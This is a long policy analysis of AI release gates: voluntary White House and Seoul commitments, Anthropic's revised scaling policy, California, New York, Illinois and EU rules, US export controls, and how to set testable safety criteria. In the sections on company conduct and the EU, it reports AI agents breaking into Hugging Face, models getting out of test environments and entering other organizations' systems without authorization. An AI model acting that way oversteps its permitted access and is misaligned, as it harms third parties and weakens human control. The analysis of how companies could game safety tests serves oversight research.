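The White House secured the first major set of promises in 2023, when fifteen companies, later joined by Apple, made eight commitments. They agreed to search their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also agreed to reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

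The wording left companies a lot of room for interpretation. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose new model merely equaled GPT-4 could argue that the commitments didn't cover it. The September version instead compared each new model with the signing company's own best one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that none of the commitments defined satisfactory conduct. The commitments did outlast some binding policy, staying in place after the government rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

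Sixteen companies, including Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish their policies on risks and safeguards, known as safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below defined limits. As written, the second promise is close to a release gate, but each company sets its own limits, judges its own evidence and decides whether to stop.

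On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document with President Trump, the latest major American safety commitment. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of controls in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These layers correspond only loosely to the parts of a release gate.

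| Part of a release gate | Nearest thing in the Joint Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Criterion | General aims, such as keeping models from hacking into systems in unintended ways |
| Evidence | The company's monitoring of its models during training and deployment |
| Tester | An internal team, then an independent external auditor, who check whether the controls work |
| Power to refuse | A committee of the company's own board, which should make sure that problems get fixed |
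| Exceptions | No rule needed, because no result blocks a release |

The external auditor is the strongest part of this arrangement. But the auditor assesses the company's controls, and a company could run every test it says it runs even when the model is too dangerous to release. Without a pass-fail criterion for the model, the auditor has no agreed basis for objecting.

The accord is not legally binding. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that officials announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". They also note that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously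 committed to them. An audit could therefore find full compliance even if no company had changed its work.

Even supporters treat the document as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the text says governments might later turn its steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a self-regulation standard but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he doubted whether the country should trust self-policing so much.

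Companies have kept signing voluntary schemes. In August they agreed to a framework for federal review, which the government has not published (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Negotiations took two months (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

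### Half marks for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the eight 2023 commitments by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording for each. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by December 31, 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, though they would have agreed on about half by chance, since about half the final answers were yes. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled each score. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vagueness of the commitments. A company can easily argue that it kept a promise if two careful readers of the same documents can't agree on whether it did.

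Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they kept their voluntary commitments, and the average was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

Some of the individual results are more informative than the averages.

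| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
| --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
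| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell their products. Every developer wants to tell customers what its model can do, and all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. They did much worse on promises that involved sharing information with outsiders or giving power to safety staff.

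The indicator on trust and safety teams comes closest to measuring engineering culture. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection did so, with documents that described safety assessments before launch and teams with the tools to block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest total score but did not earn this point.

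### Why the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did, and they have a good reason not to do so for security. If two companies protect their model weights equally well but only one publishes a description of its access controls, that company earns points and the other gets zero.

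Companies could also earn points for doing very little. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they did not make models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew about this conflict but credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

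Companies' own accounts of how they kept their commitments are not always reliable. Meta counted its published model descriptions as information sharing, although the commitment on public reporting already covered them. Salesforce cited its bounty program, which pays people who report flaws, without specifying that the program covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They thought better of an Anthropic page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, which at least lets readers check how the two are connected.

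The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, well ahead of those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues think the first group's ordinary business practices probably already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies that refused, so a high score could reflect either new practices or ones the company already had.

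Two newer scorecards use different questions, so neither shows whether companies kept the White House commitments better or worse after 2024. The 2025 review of safety frameworks graded what companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, based its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* on public evidence and a company survey. The highest overall grade in the index was a C+.

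### When a promise becomes costly

Publishing a document is much easier than holding back a model while competitors release theirs. Anthropic made this harder kind of commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability to levels of safeguards and committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

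The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, though it could still release the model. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon, even though it had not established that the model was that dangerous.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised to stop unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds published safety goals and regular risk reports.

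Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer study the most capable models. It had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It believed that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting weights against the most capable governments. It had also hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into rules for everyone, but this had mostly not happened.

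The first reason is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford describes. The argument is serious and may well be right about what one company should do. But accepting it means admitting that the original promise could not do what people relied on it to do, because competition was foreseeable in 2023.

Critics think Anthropic removed a constraint when it was about to matter. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests frontier models, welcomed more transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new reports could make Anthropic's reasoning easier to criticize, but outsiders have lost the clearest test of whether the company was keeping its commitments.

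Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, has described a problem more relevant to culture, which is that the old policy created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. When a finding of danger obliges a company to pause, everyone who wants to release the model has a reason to dispute the finding, and ambiguous test results make it easier to dispute. Even engineers who fully believe in the policy can find themselves looking for the more convenient interpretation.

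Karnofsky saw this pressure as a reason to loosen the link between a finding and an automatic consequence. A supporter of release gates could instead conclude that someone outside the company should decide. The developer would still have a reason to play down what its model can do, but the people under the most pressure would no longer make the final decision. Karnofsky's account is particularly useful because he knew the policy from the inside and his account does not depend on anyone having acted in bad faith.

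### What companies have done without an order

Besides signing voluntary commitments, AI companies have published safety frameworks and the results of tests on their own models. Much of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities comes from those documents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models entering other organizations' systems without authorization. These voluntary measures also give lawmakers the kind of trial run that Wildeford describes.

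Companies have sometimes held models back too. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These measures are better evidence of good intentions than any framework, because they delay training and sales, which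 are worth a great deal to an AI company.

A training delay at one company seems to do little to slow AI development overall. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length. An effect that small is plausible because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and other companies don't stop at all. The estimate doesn't measure the value of the security and alignment work that Anthropic delayed training to do.

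A voluntary delay also doesn't prove that promises work as well as gates. CD Projekt chose to delay Cyberpunk 2077 too, but not for long enough. Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and can end it at any time. It may also have expected tougher rules, as some device makers probably did before the UK's security law. In that case, the prospect of binding rules would partly explain the voluntary delay.

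### Inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Duball, citing the New York Times, reports that staff had raised concerns about the security of such models months earlier and that the company ignored them. Emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which did not include adequate security checks.

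This resembles the Challenger accident, where investigators found that people close to the problem had doubts that did not stop the launch. Emails written before an incident are strong evidence that someone raised a concern, but weaker evidence of how the company usually treats concerns. Reporters look for warnings after something has gone wrong, and few people look for the warnings that managers acted on.

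By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's judgment deserves more weight than an average employee's because researchers use safety reports, among other documents, to score companies. If he is right, a company can score well on such documents even when its culture is broken. One person's opinion can't establish that, and Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI on evidence from 2024, so the culture could have deteriorated since.

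The dismissals that followed are harder to interpret. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

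The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak responded that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know, and a company can enforce a reasonable policy more eagerly when the information is embarrassing. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

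The effect on culture depends only partly on who is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Engineers who can't tell which conversations with outside testers would get them fired have good reason to avoid such conversations. This matters for the Joint Commitment too, since an external auditor depends on employees who are willing to answer questions.

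There was dissent at Anthropic too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. The two may disagree less than their choices suggest, because a person can think today's safeguards are adequate for today's models and still be alarmed about where the industry is going. A release gate would address whether safeguards are adequate for current models but might do nothing about the industry's direction.

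Testimony from each side is also biased. People who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, and people who stay may own shares, want to keep their jobs or know reassuring things that they cannot publish. A handful of named cases among thousands of employees can prove that disagreement exists, and sometimes that managers received a particular warning, but not how common such warnings are or whether staff under a binding gate would have raised them more freely. CD Projekt's developers worked under two gates and still had to confront their directors over unrealistic deadlines.

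Departures may change a company's culture as well as reveal it. On October 8, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If the most worried people follow that advice, a later survey of the remaining staff could show rising confidence in the safeguards even if the safeguards had not improved. To avoid this, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, including those who leave. Companies could help by publishing how often safety reviewers objected to a release and how many of those releases went ahead unchanged.

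## Which rules can now stop the release of a frontier model

The Joint Commitment and the companies' own policies leave the final decision on a release with the company. Several laws now cover the same companies, but as of December 2026 none of those described here requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Three American states have passed laws that require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model that is already on sale. The US government has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 it used export controls to end public access to two models, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

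The table sets out the five parts of a gate for each regime, with dates and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | US executive order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Order June 2, 2026; framework August 2026 |
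| Criterion | The company's own framework | The company's own framework | The company's own framework | The company's own risk limits, which it must justify | Classified test of hacking ability |
| Evidence before release | Public report, at or before release | Public report and ownership statement | Public report and ownership statement | Report to the EU's AI Office | 30 days of government access, if the company agrees |
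| Who judges it | The company | The company | The company, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The company; the AI Office can run its own tests | The National Security Agency and other agencies |
| Who can refuse | Only the company | Only the company | Only the company | The company; the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model | Nobody under the order, though export controls have had that effect |
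| Exceptions | The company can revise its framework | The company can revise its framework | The company can revise its framework | None for unacceptable risk, but the company decides what is acceptable | Unpublished |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the order |

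### State laws that make companies publish

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of their risk assessments. They can publish it at the moment of release, so no outsider has to read it first.

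SB 53 comes closest to a release gate where it fines companies that break their own frameworks. If a company's framework says it will not release a model with a certain capability until particular safeguards are in place, that promise becomes a legal duty. But the company can revise the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for over a month when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the law did not require Anthropic to keep that promise. The fine also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vague promises are hard to break.

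The fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year makes $1 million in sales about every 26 minutes. The fine alone gives such a company little reason to hold back a profitable model, though several violations could add up, and the company may fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

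Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires harm that has already happened, either loss of control that kills or injures someone or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An AI system that broke into another company's computers without causing that much harm would count only if it also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the Hugging Face break-in.

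SB 53 bears most directly on engineering culture through its protections for some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients, so the protection against punishment would not obviously have covered the conversations at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers.

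New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies much of SB 53. The main differences, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement contains names, addresses and owners but nothing about whether the model is safe, so the requirement is not a safety license. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

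Illinois went further when its governor signed a similar law on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The details below and the penalties in the table come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law. That text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report.

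An audit like this could reveal that managers routinely ignore the safety team, which no published framework would show. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and the company may have released several models since the last audit. It does not have to withdraw any of them if the audit is unfavorable.

### The EU can withdraw a model but does not approve one

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from what those models can do. Most of these providers chose to comply by signing a code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that refused. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and can expect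 more requests for information.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains a complete release gate, but the company applies it to its own model. The company defines measurable capability levels for the main risks, including at least one that its model has not reached. It explains which risks it will accept and why, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

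Before putting the model on the market, the company also sends a report on its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is more demanding than publishing a summary, because specialists at the AI Office can ask for the evidence behind the report. The company does not have to wait for their approval before releasing the model.

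Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order the company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing to provide information or access. The 3% maximum is about eleven days' revenue, and Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

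These powers can stop a model, but unlike a permit requirement, they don't keep it off the market while the regulator decides. The FDA has to finish reviewing a high-risk medical device before it can be sold, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the product. Under the EU's system, a model stays on sale while the AI Office investigates, so the same delay leaves it on the market.

Staffing is a serious concern. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation to expand the AI Office's capacity in this area to at least 160 people by 2030. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. A company can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission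 can then make them binding, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable without a new law.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler had found the AI Office's earlier approach very cooperative. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

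By late November the Commission was still collecting information about these incidents. An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged EU leaders to escalate if necessary, from evaluations to fines to removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The false privacy labels on Apple's store are a good reason to take that request seriously.

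### How the US government stopped a model without a licensing law

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 by signing an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models like Mythos and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

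Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains how the review is supposed to work. The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses a model's hacking ability with classified tests and decides whether the framework covers it. If it does, the developer gives the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier plan reportedly allowed 90 days. The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify when the public may use the model.

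Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict what a company can supply to foreigners, but in this case the public lost access to both models. Anthropic and the administration then discussed whether the controls could end. Both models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

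On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company said it had planned a wider launch but was limiting the release at the government's request. It had also told the government who the partners were. On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

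In early August, a White House official said that the framework was complete. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says it invites companies to have their models' offensive abilities tested before wide release. The administration has not published it. As of early November, officials were refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

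The administration's case is about national security. Early access lets officials find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. A White House spokesperson said the president's team was working to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The July break-ins made such fears harder to dismiss, although they do not show that the June controls were proportionate. Another argument is that the government could act faster this way than by waiting for Congress, which had passed no law giving officials a more orderly way to refuse a model.

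Critics reply that the result is a license without public rules. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that the steps together created such a system, though no single step did. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company could hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner also fears favoritism, since an official with unlimited discretion could let one company release its model while holding back a rival's. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

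Some objections come from people closer to the administration. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has since joined OpenAI, told Axios that the government had been willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". Just Security's analysis, written before the export controls, raises a separate concern that large companies may like an arrangement they help design and smaller competitors find hard to enter.

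That analysis also predicted that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit that no statute authorized. The prediction may be right, but the government avoided testing it by using export controls, which have their own legal basis. A government with broad powers over trade doesn't need a dedicated AI release gate to stop a model. So the lack of a licensing law is less reassuring to companies than it looks, and less useful to anyone who wants predictable safety checks.

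The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence that a credible threat changes launch decisions, but weaker evidence about engineering. OpenAI had already built the model, and its announcement concerned who could use it and when. A 12-day delay may help people defending banks and hospitals without changing how engineers work on the next model.

### What an unpublished criterion can teach engineers

A refusal is expensive whether or not the criterion is public, but it gives engineers a reason to do more safety work only if that work can affect the outcome. Suppose a refusal would cost a company $100 million and extra safety work costs $10 million. With a published criterion, the work might raise the chance of passing from 60% to 95%, which is worth $35 million. If nobody outside the government knows what will count as a failure, the work might raise the chance to only 65%, which is worth $5 million.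 A company whose only reason for the work was to avoid a refusal would do it in the first case but not in the second.

The company might then spend its money on something that improves its chances more. Axios reports that without clear rules, companies can end up dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy. Just Security quotes advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. That advice is sensible, but it is about lobbying. The iPhone developers who tried to guess Apple's unwritten standards were at least guessing about features of their own apps.

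There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Publishing detailed hacking problems could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well on the known problems without changing anything else. Engineers who don't know which risks an examiner will look at also have a reason to take care with all of them, which should shrink the gap between tested and untested risks.

These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the standard itself. A driving examiner can choose the route on the day because everyone already knows the rules of the road. An AI regulator could publish the kinds of attack that matter, the level of ability that triggers a restriction and the safeguards that would lift it, while keeping the individual problems classified. The order allows the NSA to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so engineers at a tested company may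 learn a good deal from a detailed result, but other companies would learn only that a model had been held back.

By the same reasoning, the published frameworks in California and Europe are weakened by letting each company write its own criterion. Engineers can read the criterion in advance, which helps them plan, but because their company can relax it, it puts less pressure on a design than an equally clear standard that the company couldn't relax. None of the regimes yet combines a published limit set by outsiders with the power to refuse a first release. The American review is also much narrower than the others, since it measures hacking ability. A model could pass it and still give expert help with a biological weapon, a risk that the state laws name.

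### Evidence of change in the first year

Counting new safety frameworks would be a poor way to judge SB 53, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. It passed the law partly because their reporting was inconsistent. A framework that first appeared in 2026 may be partly a result of the law, unlike one published in 2024. Comparing developers that had no framework before the law with those that did would be more informative, as would checking whether companies made their promises vaguer once they could be fined for breaking them.

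The early assessments deal mainly with how the laws should work. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices while the state gains some ability to check their claims.

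Singer and colleagues say several basic questions are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California needs to improve its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These early implementation problems mean the state may not yet be able to do much of the verifying, but they don't show that the approach has failed.

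Outsiders also cannot count the incidents companies have reported. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymized totals until January 1, 2027. New York's first summary comes a year later. A high total could mean that models are dangerous or that companies report conscientiously.

The number of voluntary incident reports could be better evidence of culture. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report serious incidents involving models below its computing threshold. A company that did so would be taking more care than the law requires, like a device maker that adopts a security practice the UK leaves optional. The Office of Emergency Services could publish the number of these reports without naming anyone.

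In the most prominent legal action so far, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet ruled on that allegation. Proving it would not by itself prove a breach of SB 53, which sets no general standard for adequate safeguards. To fine OpenAI under that law, the state would have to show a more specific violation, such as a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the company's own framework.

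If the case reveals internal messages about testing, outsiders could learn more about who raised concerns and who overruled them than they have from any published framework. The case may also lead companies to write fewer such messages, since engineers who expect a lawyer to read their doubts later have a reason to raise them by phone or not at all.

According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how they changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices after the recent incidents. Even candid answers would be hard to interpret, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. A company that tightened its controls in August could have been responding to the new powers, the break-in or both.

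## Writing safety criteria that a model can fail

A regulator that wanted both a published limit and the power to refuse a release would first have to decide what to test. A frontier model could be tested against at least four kinds of criteria, and a company could meet any of them without making its model safer.

### Four kinds of criterion

| Criterion | Example | What it catches | How to meet it without a safer model |
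| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability limit | The model can't break into a defended network | Dangerous abilities, even in a model that usually behaves well | Test with poor tools or too little time, so the ability doesn't show |
| Limit on harmful behavior | The model deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | Bad behavior in the situations tested | Train the model on situations that resemble the test |
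| Required safeguard | A filter screens requests about biological weapons | Missing protection | Install a filter that is easy to get around |
| Safety case | The company argues that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use | Gaps between tests, such as two safeguards that fail together | Write a persuasive argument and leave out awkward evidence |

A capability limit doesn't require anyone to predict how people will use the model. However, it blocks models with good safeguards as well as those with none, which adds to the pressure inside a company to declare that a model falls below the threshold. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers weren't very good. The criterion should therefore specify the testing effort as well as the task, including the tools, number of attempts and hours of expert time.

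Safeguards are the easiest thing to check and the easiest to provide in name only, as Casio's unusable reporting form showed. A better criterion would specify what the safeguard has to achieve, for example that a team of experts can't get past the filter in 200 hours of trying.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It suits a product whose dangers nobody can list in advance, but it has no obvious failing result. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that a numerical limit at least involves a concrete measurement, so it is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. One remedy is to make the company divide its argument into separate claims and state in advance what result would refute each one. An examiner could reject any claim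 that no result could refute.

These criteria work best together. A capability test can determine which safeguards a model needs, attacks and behavior tests can show whether the safeguards work, and a safety case can deal with whatever is left.

### How many trials a rate limit needs

Suppose the criterion is that a model must delete files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the tester wants 95% confidence. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is 0.999ⁿ. The tester needs that chance to be 5% or less:

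0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 trials with no failure. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of trials needed, so a limit of 1 in a million would require about 3 million with no failure.

A model that meets the criterion can easily fail this test. A model that fails once in 2,000 tasks is twice as safe as the criterion requires, but its chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure is 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need to be about 58 times as safe as the criterion requires.

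A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to developers without being easier on bad models.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| About 19,440 | 12 | 5% | 82% | Over 99% |

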